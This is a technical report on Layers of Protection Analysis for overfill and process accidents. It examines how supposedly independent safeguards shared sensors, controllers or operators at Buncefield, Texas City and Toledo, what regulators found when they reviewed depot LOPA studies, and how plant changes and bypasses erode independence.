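The depot had run tanks without working switches for long periods before. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept the tank in use and did not replace the switch until 1 July. A PFD of 0.01 allows a trip to be unavailable for less than four days a year, so those 12 weeks equalled about 23 years of allowed downtime. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran without a switch for at least nine months, equal to 75 years of allowed downtime.

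The Competent Authority observes that the gauge was unreliable and the switch inoperable, so each fault increased the site's dependence on the other device. At least one supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable, but no manager looked at the gauge and the switch together.

The fire also disabled a safeguard against a different consequence, groundwater pollution. It burned the sealant in the joints of several bunds, which let fuel and firefighting water escape into the groundwater. A bund with metal strips in its joints withstood the fire without leaking significantly. An analyst who credits a bund against pollution therefore has to consider whether it will survive if the spill ignites.

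### Texas City, 2005

The accident at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 began during the restart of the raffinate splitter, a 52-metre distillation tower that separated a petroleum liquid into lighter and heavier products. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the official investigation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that establishes the causes of chemical accidents but does not regulate plants.

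The tower's level transmitter measured only the bottom 2.7 metres. It triggered an alarm at 72 per cent of its range, and a separate switch was supposed to trigger another at about 78 per cent. Operators could also check the level through a sight glass on the tower, or ask a colleague outside to check it. If the pressure rose too high, three relief valves would open and discharge into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air.

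#### The order of failure

The night shift began filling the tower at 2.15 a.m. The transmitter's alarm sounded at 3.09 a.m., but the separate alarm did not sound when the level passed its set point. The operator stopped filling at a reading of 99 per cent, when the liquid was actually about 4 metres deep.

The day shift resumed filling at 9.51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about where the products should go, the operator at the control board kept the tower's outlet valve closed. Liquid flowed in for about three hours and almost none flowed out. By 1.04 p.m. the level was 48 metres, but the transmitter read 78 per cent and falling.

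This type of transmitter measures the level from the buoyancy of a float-like weight, called a displacer. Once the liquid covers the displacer, a further rise does not change the reading. As the liquid heats up, it becomes less dense and buoys the displacer less, so the reading falls. The refinery had not calibrated the instrument for the liquid's density at operating temperature.

At 1.14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves below. The valves opened and released nearly 200,000 litres. The blowdown drum filled, liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded at 1.20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180.

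#### Shared equipment and separate faults

The operators controlled the level with the same transmitter that operated the first alarm, so a fault in it could have affected both. Unlike the alarms at Buncefield, this one sounded, and it stayed on for the whole startup. The operators ignored it because they routinely filled the tower well past the alarm's set point, fearing that a lower level would interrupt the flow to the furnace. Because the alarm was always on during startups, it could not warn them when one was going wrong.

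Better calibration would have removed the misleading fall in the reading but would not have revealed the true level, because the transmitter could not measure above 2.7 metres. The transmitter was therefore ineffective against this scenario as well as faulty.

Two instruments can fail for unrelated reasons and still mislead the same person in the same way. The separate alarm failed because of worn and misaligned parts, which had nothing to do with the transmitter. But the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had really fallen, as the transmitter wrongly showed. Nobody on the shift knew the alarm's set point.

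The sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years, which prevented visual checks. It also contributed to the transmitter's false reading, because technicians needed the glass to check the transmitter's calibration. The same leaking isolation valves had delayed repairs to both instruments, and staff could not replace the valves while the unit was running. The refinery replaced them during the shutdown before the accident, but supervisors postponed the transmitter repair until after the startup because they thought there was too little time.

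The relief system depended on the instruments it was supposed to back up. A safety review had concluded that overfilling the tower was not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and alarm. The relief valves opened as intended, but the drum was too small for the liquid and the stack had no flare to burn the vapour. The steam-heated vessel has the same kind of dependence, because its relief valve is large enough only if the trip works.

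Neglect affected all of these instruments. CSB found that technicians had no written procedures for testing them and that the transmitter's data sheet was out of date. The maintenance software was not set up to identify equipment that failed repeatedly, and staff could close a job before finishing the work. Technicians tested the blowdown drum's alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the damage that probably stopped it from working in the accident. The day before the startup, a supervisor halted the checks of critical alarms for lack of time and then initialled them as complete.

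The faults differed, but proper testing before the startup could have found each one. This is stronger evidence of a common organizational cause than the contractor's role at Buncefield.

#### The credit on paper and in practice

BP had not carried out a LOPA on the unit and had scheduled the first for 2008. A 1993 hazard study had listed the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, so a later LOPA team might well have credited them. The table uses typical PFDs for a scenario that starts with a transmitter giving a false reading.

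| Apparent layer | PFD in an uncritical LOPA | PFD in a correct LOPA | PFD on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the transmitter | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate high-level alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Check of the sight glass | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relief valves and blowdown drum | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| All together | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the transmitter misled the operators once every 10 years, the uncritical study would predict one release every million years. The correct study would credit only the separate alarm and predict one every 100 years. It would not credit the sight glass, because the same board operator who had to answer the alarm would also have to ask for the check. It would not credit the relief system, because the drum could not safely contain the liquid. With the separate alarm broken, the predicted frequency rises to one release every 10 years.

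Dependent and ineffective layers therefore account for a factor of 10,000, and the broken alarm for another factor of 10. At Buncefield, by contrast, neglect probably mattered more than the shared gauge. If the scenario starts instead with the board operator wrongly keeping the outlet valve closed, HSE's simplest rule would also remove the credit for the separate alarm, because the same person would have to respond to it.

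A correct LOPA would probably have shown that the tower needed an automatic trip to stop the feed when the liquid level was high. The tower had no such trip. The CSB recommends them, separate from the normal controls, for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences.

### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a chain of problems that began well before the fatal release. Reuters' *bp's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire* (2023) reports that early in this chain, a relief valve in the system feeding the naphtha hydrotreater opened at 3.20 a.m. and again at 8 a.m. Another opened around the same time and began vibrating, which damaged the pipework and released about 29 tonnes of naphtha,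 a flammable liquid similar to petrol.

The refinery shut down some units and kept others running in unusual arrangements. One tower in the coker gas plant was handling only vapour. That evening a board operator opened a valve, which sent liquid naphtha into the tower. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally contains no liquid. According to CSB's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023), the drum began to fill at about 6.09 p.m.

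The drum then overflowed towards the furnaces. The board operator told staff by radio to drain the drum as fast as they could. The brothers opened valves and removed a flange, and naphtha escaped onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6.46 p.m.

#### Three safeguards on paper

The refinery's hazard studies had considered an overflow from the tower into the drum and listed operator intervention, the safety instrumented systems on the furnaces and the emergency relief valves as safeguards. CSB concluded that neither the furnace systems nor the relief valves were effective in preventing liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system. A furnace trip can shut off a burner, and a relief valve can limit pressure, but neither stops naphtha from flowing into the drum, so operator intervention was the only listed safeguard that could stop the overflow.

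The control system recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. CSB treats more than 10 alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, meaning more than a person can respond to effectively. It found that the flood caused delays and errors in responding to critical alarms and in communication between shifts. It writes that the night shift might have recognized and stopped the overflow if there had been fewer alarms.

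The protection layers did not meet the requirement that they be independent of the initiating event and the conditions around it. The earlier upset put the tower into an unusual mode of operation and overloaded the operators who had to notice that something had gone wrong. Another level alarm with its own sensor would have helped little, because it would have relied on the same operators.

The evidence of dependence at Toledo is less direct than the stuck gauge at Buncefield, because an overloaded operator may still catch the right alarm. The CSB also listed no shared sensor or valve among the causes. Toledo therefore shows dependence through people and working conditions, as well as safeguards that could not have prevented the overflow.

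Suppose a study gave each of the three safeguards a PFD of 0.1, for a combined 0.001. A correct study would exclude the furnace systems and the relief valves. It might give the operators a PFD of 0.1 for an isolated problem, but a PFD close to 1 during a refinery-wide upset. If half of all tower overflows happened during such upsets, the operators' average PFD would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55. The first study's figure of 0.001 would be 550 times too low.

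The human response at Toledo, draining the drum, created the release, whereas the firewater pump at Buncefield probably ignited a release that had already happened. The Toledo refinery had no procedure for a high liquid level in the drum and had not adequately considered the hazards of draining it. A LOPA that counted "operator drains the drum" only as a reduction in risk would have left out the scenario that killed the two workers.

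The neglect in this case was mainly in how BP responded to incidents, rather than in broken equipment. Chemistry World reports that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not developed new safeguards to prevent a repeat. The CSB also blames the failure to learn from earlier incidents, along with the decision to keep operating when a shutdown would have ended the upset.

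### Why accidents make poor statistics

Steve Owens, who chaired CSB, said of Toledo that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong", as Majid reports in *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*. The same is true of any accident that gets past several layers, whether or not the layers were independent. If 1,000 petrol tanks each had fully independent layers and a calculated overfill frequency of 0.0001 a year, one would still overfill about every ten years, and investigators would find that every layer on that tank had failed.

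To show that layers were dependent, investigators therefore need more than several failed layers. They need evidence of a mechanism, such as the connection between the gauge and its alarms. Such evidence is convincing even from one accident, because the alarms on Tank 912 could not have detected a stuck gauge no matter how many deliveries had ended safely.

A single accident gives much less information about how often other plants have the same problem. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tanks have a hidden fault that disables every layer, and the initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year on each tank. The 10 faulty tanks would overfill once a year in total, and the other 990 would overfill 0.099 times a year in total. About 91 per cent of the accidents would come from 1 per cent of the tanks, so a reader of accident reports could easily conclude that nearly all tanks had the fault.

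The bias can mislead a company about the value of a remedy. If the company spends its whole budget checking for that fault, it will find nothing on 99 tanks out of 100. The checks may still be worth the money, because the few faulty tanks cause most of the overfills. But the company needs to know both the share of tanks that have the fault and the share of accidents it causes, and accident reports provide only the second.

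Hindsight adds to the difficulty because investigators examine a plant that has exploded much more closely than one that has not. At Buncefield they found that all the control-room staff could change the gauge system's alarm settings, although they saw no sign that this affected the accident. Other depots may have had the same weakness for years without anyone checking for it.

CSB cites an analysis by the distillation specialist Henry Kister of 900 malfunctions in distillation towers. Half of the malfunctions at the base of the tower involved a high liquid level. This helps an engineer decide what to look for, but even a collection this large cannot by itself give the probability that a tower will overfill, because it does not count the startups that went well.

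A more useful figure comes from Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP. In 1996, it concluded from 15 years of operating data that incidents were 10 times more likely during startup than during normal operation. Such a comparison requires knowing how much time or how many operations each category covers. The result would have justified extra caution during the March 2005 startup, even if nobody had foreseen how it would fail.

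### What near misses and successful trips add

The missing information is mostly about occasions when a layer worked. Suppose a site has records of 1,000 stuck gauges on tanks whose alarm has its own sensor. The table uses the values from the earlier fault tree to compare fully separate layers against an alarm and a trip that share the inlet valve.

| Outcome | Separate layers | Shared valve |
|---|---|---|
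| The alarm and operator stop the flow | 900 | 900 |
| The alarm layer fails, but the trip works | 99 | 94.5 |
| Both fail and the tank overfills | 1 | 5.5 |

The alarm succeeds equally often in both columns, but when it fails, the trip also fails once in 100 cases with separate layers and about once in 18 with the shared valve. Accident reports add only to the bottom row, where both layers fail. Estimating the conditional probability that LOPA needs also requires the row above, where the alarm fails but the trip works.

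Such data accumulate slowly. An analyst would need about 53 demands on the trip without a failure to rule out the shared-valve figure with 95 per cent confidence. Each tank in the example places a demand on its trip once in 100 years, so a depot with 20 tanks would need about 265 years to record that many. An industry with 5,000 tanks would need just over a year, if companies shared their records and the tanks really were similar. Confirming a PFD of 0.01 would take about 300 demands without a failure, or six years across the same industry.

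Gross dependence is much easier to find. A single delivery with a stuck gauge would have been enough to show that the alarms on Tank 912 did not work in that condition, and the depot had up to 14 chances to notice. The initiating event in the same record was also hundreds of times more frequent than a typical LOPA value.

At Texas City, the level in the tower passed both alarm set points during the night, about ten hours before the explosion, but only one alarm sounded. This was evidence that the other alarm's switch was broken, but nobody noticed or reported it. CSB also found that most startups of the unit had involved high levels in the tower, and that the unit's blowdown stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. In February 1994, another tower in the unit overfilled after a blockage, with a misleading level reading, and its relief valves opened. The hazard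 study revised in 1998 did not address this incident.

These near misses came to light through investigations of major accidents, so they are a selected sample too. At other depots, gauges may have stuck just as often while working switches prevented any overfill. The regulators' reviews of LOPA studies after Buncefield partly address this problem because they covered depots that had not exploded, but the studies record how companies expected their layers to perform, not how they performed.

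Voluntary reporting is also weak because a badly run site is likely to overlook more of its own near misses. Buncefield's defect log omitted 14 gauge failures, which would have made the tank look better than one at a conscientious site that had recorded three. A company that compared sites by their reports could easily send its engineers to the wrong site.

Control system records can supply some of the missing data without anyone filing a report. The CSB used electronic records from the previous five years to examine 19 startups of the Texas City tower, and found that most had departed from the written procedure. BP could have done this before the accident. A search for times when the reading passed 78 per cent but the separate alarm did not sound might have found the worn switch, if the system had recorded both signals.

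## What regulators found when they checked real studies

After Buncefield, British regulators reviewed fuel depots' LOPA studies, which show how companies applied the independence rules in practice. The depots had to complete their first studies by June 2007. By May 2008, regulators had checked a sample and found "fundamental" errors, according to UKOPA (2008), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators.

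### Fifteen studies, read on paper

The most detailed account comes from the Health and Safety Laboratory, which does research for HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) draws on data from 15 studies that HSE supplied and examines seven of them closely, calling the companies A to G. The reviewers had no other knowledge of the sites and took each company's description at face value, so they warn that some of their comments may be wrong.

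Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarm layers. One alarm came from the tank's automatic gauge and the other from a separate high-level sensor, but both needed an operator to respond. At the other four sites, the second layer was a trip that closed the inlet valve automatically.

Chambers and colleagues found that many of the studies did not show that their layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or programmable controller. They do not say how many studies this was true of, but they note at least one possible dependence in each of the seven they examined closely.

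| Company | How the tanks fill | Possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A | From ships | The initiating events include operators' checks of the gauge, and the first layer counts operators watching the same gauge |
| B | From rail cars and a pipeline | Both alarm layers use one programmable controller |
| C | From rail cars | The alarm and the automatic trip appear to share a logic solver |
| D | From ships and a pipeline | The same operator has to notice a gauge failure and respond to both alarms |
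| E | From other tanks on the site | The same operator appears to respond to both alarms |
| F | From a pipeline | Gauge failure starts the scenario, and the only layer includes the same control system |
| G | From a process plant | Gauge failure starts the scenario, and one layer consists of the gauge's alarms |

At Companies A and F, the independence problem was between the initiating event and a protection layer. At the other five companies, protection layers appeared to share something with each other.

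A study that fails to show independence may still describe a plant whose layers are independent. Company A, for example, stated that different operators handled its two layers, and the reviewers would accept both layers if that was true. Reviewers can also accept layers that are not independent, because they cannot find a dependence that the documents they work from leave out. For example, a LOPA of Tank 912 at Buncefield would not have mentioned the missing padlock on the tank's high-level switch.

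### How much the errors changed the results

The review reproduces enough of the companies' figures to recalculate some of the results. The effect of a false credit varied widely, and in some studies other mistakes mattered more.

#### Company G: alarms on a failed gauge

Company G assumed 0.95 initiating events a year, of which 0.7 were failures of the level instrument or the gauging system. It credited the gauge's alarms against every initiating event. Removing that credit for the instrument and gauging failures raises the calculated accident frequency by a factor of 2.7. The increase is modest because the company had claimed a PFD of only 0.3 for the alarms.

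The same study reduced the accident frequency by a factor of 5 for staff training and by another factor of 2 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues considered both credits inappropriate in a LOPA. Removing them raises the frequency by a factor of 10, which is a larger correction than removing the false credit for the alarms.

#### Company B: two alarms, one controller

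Company B called its second alarm layer "partially" independent. The layer had its own float switch, but its signal appeared to pass through the same controller as the gauge's alarms.

| Layers credited | Calculated accidents a year | PFD needed from a new trip |
|---|---|---|
| Both alarm layers | 0.0000093 | 0.11 |
| Gauge alarms only | 0.00038 | 0.0026 |

The site would hardly have needed a new trip if both layers were credited, since a PFD of 0.11 falls just short of SIL 1, but it needed SIL 2 if only one was. Company B's consultant credited only one layer because the controller's software was not certified, and therefore recommended a SIL 2 system. This avoided the worst effect of the shared controller, although the sharing was not the consultant's reason.

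The company also used a fault tree to claim that its gauging system and operator would fail 0.000211 times per filling. With 192 fillings a year, that is 0.04 failures a year, less than half the minimum of about 0.09 that the standard allows for an ordinary control system. Correcting this hardly changes the total number of demands, because the company expected nearly 12 human errors a year.

The reviewers would give neither alarm layer credit against gauge failures unless the company included common-cause failures in the calculation. With no credit, 0.09 gauge failures a year would cause 0.09 overfills a year, while all the human errors together would cause about 0.023 at the PFDs the company claimed. Gauge failures would then cause about 80 per cent of the overfills, though they make up less than 1 per cent of the demands.

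#### Companies A and D: multiplied human errors

Company A divided each human error into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. One of its initiating events was a tank with less room than expected. For this to happen, an outside inspector had to misread the level when dipping the tank, and an operator had to miss the mistake when checking the gauge. The company gave each error a probability of 0.001. With 14 ethanol deliveries a year, the result was 0.000014 events a year, or about one every 71,000 years.

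In the worst case, whatever misled the inspector would always mislead the operator too, and the frequency would be 0.014 a year, or one event in 71 years. This shows how much the result depends on the two people making their errors independently.

The study put the accident frequency from ethanol deliveries at 2 per cent of the company's target. If the inspector and the operator were fully dependent, the frequency would rise to 47 per cent of the target, which is still acceptable. But the first protection layer also consisted of operators watching the gauge. If a wrong gauge reading caused the original mistake, that layer should get no credit either, and the frequency rises to 2.4 times the target. In this calculation, only the two corrections together would have changed the company's conclusion that it needed no further protection.

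Company D multiplied five probabilities for the case of a ship carrying too much fuel and calculated one such event in 300 million years, before counting any protection layer. Two of the five probabilities were for checks that relied on the tank gauge, and the first protection layer relied on the same gauge.

Chambers and colleagues concluded that splitting errors in this way had made Company A's frequencies too low. Across the 15 studies, the total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.0002 a year at Company A to nearly 12 a year at Company B. Company B filled its tank more often, but its frequency per filling was still about 3,700 times higher. The reviewers suspected that Company B had been too pessimistic, so the true rates probably lie between the two.

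#### Two alarms and one operator

Five of the 15 studies, including Company D's, gave each of the two alarm layers a PFD of 0.19. At Company D, this combined a 0.1 chance that the equipment fails with a 0.1 chance that the operator does. Multiplying the two PFDs gives a 0.036 probability that both layers fail. If one operator responds to both alarms, and always misses the second after missing the first, that probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.109. In that case, wherever a study credits both layers, the calculated accident frequency is about a third of what it should be.

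### Whether companies chose too little protection

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a SIL-rated system, typically one that would close the inlet valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position, given the faults in the calculations. Some consultants recommended more protection than their own calculations required. Company D's calculation required a PFD of 0.076, but its consultant recommended 0.005, which is 15 times stricter and more than covers the factor of three from sharing an operator.

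Company E had less margin. It multiplied PFDs of 0.1 and 0.085 for two alarms that the same operator appeared to answer. The reviewers would have discounted one of these layers, which makes the combined PFD about 12 times higher. The company calculated that it needed a new trip with a PFD of 0.003, which is in SIL 2. The reviewers thought correcting all the inconsistencies would probably require ten times more risk reduction, which would be SIL 3. They still regarded the SIL 2 system as the most important of the proposed improvements.

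A false credit is most dangerous when the study concludes that the site needs nothing new. Three companies claimed that their existing systems already met their targets:

- Company A stored kerosene and ethanol, which the reviewers considered unlikely to cause an explosion like Buncefield.
- Company C calculated a risk just under half its limit. That margin is much smaller than the factor of 10 it claimed for an alarm that appeared to share a logic solver with the trip. The reviewers still thought the existing trip looked adequate, subject to a check on site, partly because a delivery by rail car is less likely to spill a large amount.
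- Company F, which stored kerosene, later decided to install a SIL 2 system anyway.

So none of the seven is a clear case of a company leaving a petrol tank without an automatic trip because of a false claim of independence. The review did not cover whether companies installed what their consultants recommended.

### How representative the studies were

HSE chose the 15 studies, and the reviewers picked seven to cover different kinds of site and delivery, so neither group was a random sample. Five of the seven had elements shared between layers. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true proportion of studies anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent.

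The 15 studies may also reflect fewer than 15 separate judgments. Companies A and D used nearly the same list of initiating events, the same PFD of 0.19 for each layer and the same vague risk target. A shared consultant or template would explain this, and one consultant's habit could then appear as a fault at several companies.

Only about 50 British sites had petrol tanks large enough to come under the later guidance, so 15 studies could cover a sizeable part of the industry. The review is good evidence that consultants and companies at British fuel depots made these errors soon after Buncefield, but it gives little basis for estimating how often such errors occur at refineries or chemical plants, or at the same depots today.

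### What the new guidance changed

Regulators discussed the findings with industry before publishing them. The Energy Institute's *Technical workshop proceedings* (2009) record a July 2008 meeting of about 40 delegates that included a session on the LOPA review. The Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) published its guidance in December 2009.

The guidance lists 19 common failings in the early studies. Two are errors in judging independence: counting the benefit of the same human task twice, and ignoring common-cause failures of equipment. Most of the others concern data, risk targets or the chance of ignition and death.

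Besides asking for better studies, the group made SIL 1 the minimum for overfill protection on large petrol tanks. HSE expects this protection to be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge and preferably automatic. A company that wants an alternative must show that a separate automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere. The alternative must still include protection to SIL 1.

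This minimum limits the harm a poor study can do. An analyst who wrongly credits a second alarm may still specify a SIL 1 trip where the tank needs SIL 2, but cannot use the LOPA to justify having no SIL-rated protection. The drawback is that a site with independent layers may have to install a system that its own calculation does not require. That seems reasonable given how many of the early studies failed to demonstrate independence.

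### The same errors in the second review

Regulators then asked the 50 sites for studies that followed the new guidance. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, report that several of the old errors remained. Some companies still counted a gauge's alarm as protection in scenarios that began with that gauge failing.

In one study, an operator read the level from the gauge and a second operator confirmed it by dipping the tank. The company gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two probabilities to get one failure in a million. If the second operator missed one in ten of the first operator's errors, the correct figure would be one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Chambers and Pearson also considered 0.001 optimistic for either operator. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist on its team.

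Other studies described an alarm layer as only a sensor and an alarm, without saying who would respond or how they would stop the flow. A reviewer cannot check whether layers share an operator or a valve if the study does not name them.

Some companies also claimed failure rates for individual parts of the control system that were below the standard's minimum for the whole system. In the paper's example, the sensor, logic solver and valve have failure rates of 0.0000035, 0.0000015 and 0.000005 an hour. Each is below the minimum of 0.00001, but they add up to it. An analyst who enters only the sensor's rate gets an initiating event frequency about a third of what it should be.

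Double counting also affected the conditional modifiers, the probabilities that an overfill leads to deaths. Some companies used low staffing to justify a small chance that anyone would be near the tank, and then used it again to justify a small chance of death. Company A had done the same in the first review, with a factor of 0.1 each time. The second factor should be the chance that someone within reach of the fire or explosion dies, which the number of staff on site has little effect on.

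Chambers and Pearson found a similar problem with data sources. An analyst may look up a failure rate in two databases and take their agreement as confirmation, when one figure was copied from the other. They advise treating identical values as a sign of copying. One engineer told them that his company had always used its error probabilities, but he did not know where they came from.

Regulators found better supporting evidence in some later studies than in 2006, when most companies had justified a figure by citing a single source. But the paper does not count the errors, so it is unclear whether mistakes about independence had become less common. It does show that some companies still made them after guidance for their own industry had explained the rules.

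### Later reviews and evidence from elsewhere

In a paper based on 20 years of reviewing studies, Chambers describes another habit that can hide dependence. A team takes one line from its hazard study, such as a delivery to the wrong tank, and assesses that initiating event without looking for others that lead to the same accident. The gauge's alarm may be a valid layer against that event, so the team has no reason to consider that a stuck gauge would disable the alarm.

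In Chambers's example, the most demanding single event requires a trip with a PFD of 0.017 (SIL 1), while all five events together require 0.0046 (SIL 2). He says he has seen many studies that covered only one event, but he gives no count.

The findings from outside Britain's fuel depots come from a more selective set of cases. The CSB examined Toledo's ineffective safeguards because people had died there. Bridges and colleagues report that some organizations count one safety function as two layers, but they are consultants, so they see the companies that hire them.

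## Keeping layers independent as the plant changes

Even after a sound LOPA, protection layers can lose their independence within a year. Engineers replace instruments, upgrade controllers and move alarms, and managers change the shift rota. Any of these changes can connect two layers that used to be separate, even if each layer still works as well as before.

### How separate layers become connected

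| Change | Why the site makes it | What the layers now share |
|---|---|---|
| A transmitter fails, and an engineer uses the signal from another layer's transmitter | The plant can run without waiting for a spare | A sensor |
| An alarm moves from its own panel to the main control screen | Operators have one place to look | A display, and often a controller |
| One new controller replaces two old ones | The old models are obsolete | A logic solver and its software |
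| A staffing cut leaves one operator to make two responses | It saves money | A person |
| A bypass stays on after a repair | Someone forgot it, or the repair is unfinished | Nothing, unless one switch bypasses both, but a layer is missing |

An upgrade can improve every layer and still make an accident more likely. Suppose two layers each have a controller with a PFD of 0.01 and other parts with a combined PFD of 0.09. Each layer has a PFD of about 0.099, and both fail with probability 0.0098. If the company replaces the two controllers with a single shared one that has a PFD of 0.005, each layer's PFD improves to 0.095, but the probability that both fail rises by a third, to 0.013.

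A staffing cut can have a larger effect. If the person who fills the petrol tank also takes over answering its alarm, the alarm can no longer be credited against a forgotten transfer, and the calculated frequency of overfills from that cause rises tenfold.

Independence can be lost even when nobody has changed the equipment or the rota. HSE cautions that operators may come to rely on software aids, such as a warning that a transfer is near its planned stop time, to know when to act. The aid is then part of the tank's normal control, and its failure can start an overfill.

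### A register of layers and their parts

To notice these connections, a site needs a register of every credited layer and initiating event, including the parts and people each one involves. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) recommends recording each component's tag number, the drawing or procedure that covers it, and the worksheet it came from. For an operator's response, the entry should give the procedure step, the alarm and the device the operator will use.

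The consultants Bridges and Casarez find that many companies leave initiating events out of the register. They want these included because a gauge that sticks twice as often doubles the accident frequency, just as a layer that fails twice as often does. The register must also include them to show dependence, because a register that omits the filling gauge can't show that an alarm reads the same gauge.

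A technician usually starts with a broken part and may not know which accident scenarios it affects. The register therefore has to let anyone look up a part and find every layer and initiating event that involves it, as well as the reverse. Kenexis sells software that links each safeguard to every scenario where the study mentions it. To support checks of independence, the register also has to include things that rarely appear on an equipment list, such as the operator on shift, the control screen and the calibration procedure.

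### Connecting the alarm to the main gauge

Suppose the level switch for the tank's alarm fails, and the manufacturer no longer sells that model. The main gauge has a spare output, so an engineer proposes connecting the alarm to it. The job is cheap, the gauge is accurate, and the alarm will sound at the right level when someone tests it.

In the register, two claims depend on the level switch. The alarm is credited with a factor of 10 against a stuck gauge and another factor of 10 against a delivery that someone else sends to the tank by mistake. The gauge's entry shows that its failure also starts a scenario. The table shows the calculations for the change, with a PFD of 0.01 for the trip throughout.

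| What starts the overfill | Times a year | Alarm's PFD before | Alarm's PFD after | Overfills a year before | Overfills a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main gauge sticks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| The filling operator forgets the transfer | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| The inlet valve fails to close | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Someone else sends petrol to this tank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
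| Total | | | | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |

The change invalidates only the claim against the stuck gauge. The total overfill frequency roughly doubles, but overfills from a stuck gauge become ten times as frequent and exceed the company's limit of 0.0001. The company can fit a different make of level switch, which is almost certainly cheaper, or keep the new connection and buy a trip with a PFD of 0.001.

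### Reviewing a change

To find this problem, a reviewer should ask what else uses the new part as well as the old one, because the danger in the example comes from the gauge that replaced the switch. The reviewer then has to check every scenario in which the affected layers appear together.

Clause 9.4.2 of IEC 61511-1 requires the original assessment of dependence to consider independence, diversity, physical separation and common-cause failures. A change can affect any of these, so it needs the same assessment. The standard treats modification as a phase of a safety instrumented system's life, and a diagram by AIChE (2022) shows functional safety assessment and auditing running alongside all the phases. IEC's 2020 technical report lists change management among the subjects that the 2016 edition revised.

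HSE lists operational changes that a site's management-of-change procedure may not cover, including more deliveries, larger batches and a different way of using the tank. The site also needs to require a review when someone moves an alarm, changes a rota or gives an operator another task. The managers responsible for these changes have often never seen the LOPA, so they may not know to request a review.

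Reviewing changes one at a time can miss a dependence that two of them create together. Suppose an alarm and a trip have separate back-up batteries. One change moves the alarm to a new battery, and a later change moves the trip to the same battery. The second change looks as harmless as the first unless the reviewer knows that the alarm has already moved. Bridges (2014), in *Lessons Learned from Application of LOPA throughout the Process Lifecycle*, recommends updating a LOPA whenever a change affects it and adding a note for the next revalidation (the periodic update of the hazard study). For a new unit, Bridges also recommends that a team review all the changes together three to six months after startup.

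### Limits on bypasses

Clause 11.8.4 requires the company to define the longest time the safety instrumented system may stay in bypass for testing or repair while the plant runs. Marszal of Kenexis takes this limit from the PFD calculation, which already assumes a maximum repair time. He says the usual figure of 72 hours allows a device that fails at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon to wait for the day shift on Monday.

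One 72-hour bypass a year makes a trip unavailable for 0.8 per cent of the time. If the tank's PFD of 0.01 does not already allow for this, the true figure is about 0.018. A month-long bypass each year raises it to 0.09, which is barely within SIL 1.

Clause 11.8.5 requires compensating measures during a bypass. Marszal would first look for another device that does the same job. If there is none, he would assign a person, with written instructions on what to watch, when to act and how. The device or the person's response may already be a layer in the LOPA. For example, if the LOPA already counts the tank's alarm as a layer, a site that names the alarm as cover for the bypassed trip is relying on it twice.

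With the alarm on its own switch, a stuck gauge would cause an expected 0.00008 overfills during a three-day bypass of the trip, about four-fifths of the company's allowance for a whole year. With the alarm connected to the main gauge, no layer remains, and the figure rises to 0.0008, or eight times the yearly allowance. A supervisor who approves the bypass using an outdated LOPA would not know about this tenfold increase.

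Technicians can also disable a layer by forcing a signal, which means fixing its value in software regardless of what the instrument reads. Marszal's example is a level transmitter fixed at 50 per cent. On the altered tank, forcing the gauge's signal for maintenance would also stop the alarm from sounding, even though nobody had bypassed it. Clause 11.8.6 restricts forcing in programmable safety systems. Marszal reads it as allowing forcing only for maintenance, with written procedures and controlled access required if the system stays in service. The clause does not cover ordinary control systems, such as the one that runs the tank's alarm.

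Marszal recommends treating every bypass as a temporary change, with a risk review, approvals and an end date. The site's change system then keeps flagging the bypass until someone closes it.

### What an audit must establish

HSE's guidance for fuel depots gives four questions for auditing a layer's performance. The table extends them to whether the tank's alarm is independent of its gauge.

| Question | The alarm by itself | Its independence from the gauge |
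|---|---|---|
| How can performance degrade? | The switch sticks, or the operator gets out of practice | Someone connects the alarm to the gauge |
| What does the site need to check? | Test results and timed drills | The actual signal path, compared with the register |
| How often? | Often enough to support the PFD | After any change to the alarm or the gauge, and at each periodic audit |
| How can it confirm that the checks are rigorous? | Someone else watches a sample of tests | Someone from outside the project traces a sample of layers on the plant |

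Testing each layer by itself answers only the questions in the middle column. For example, the altered alarm would pass every test done while the gauge was working.

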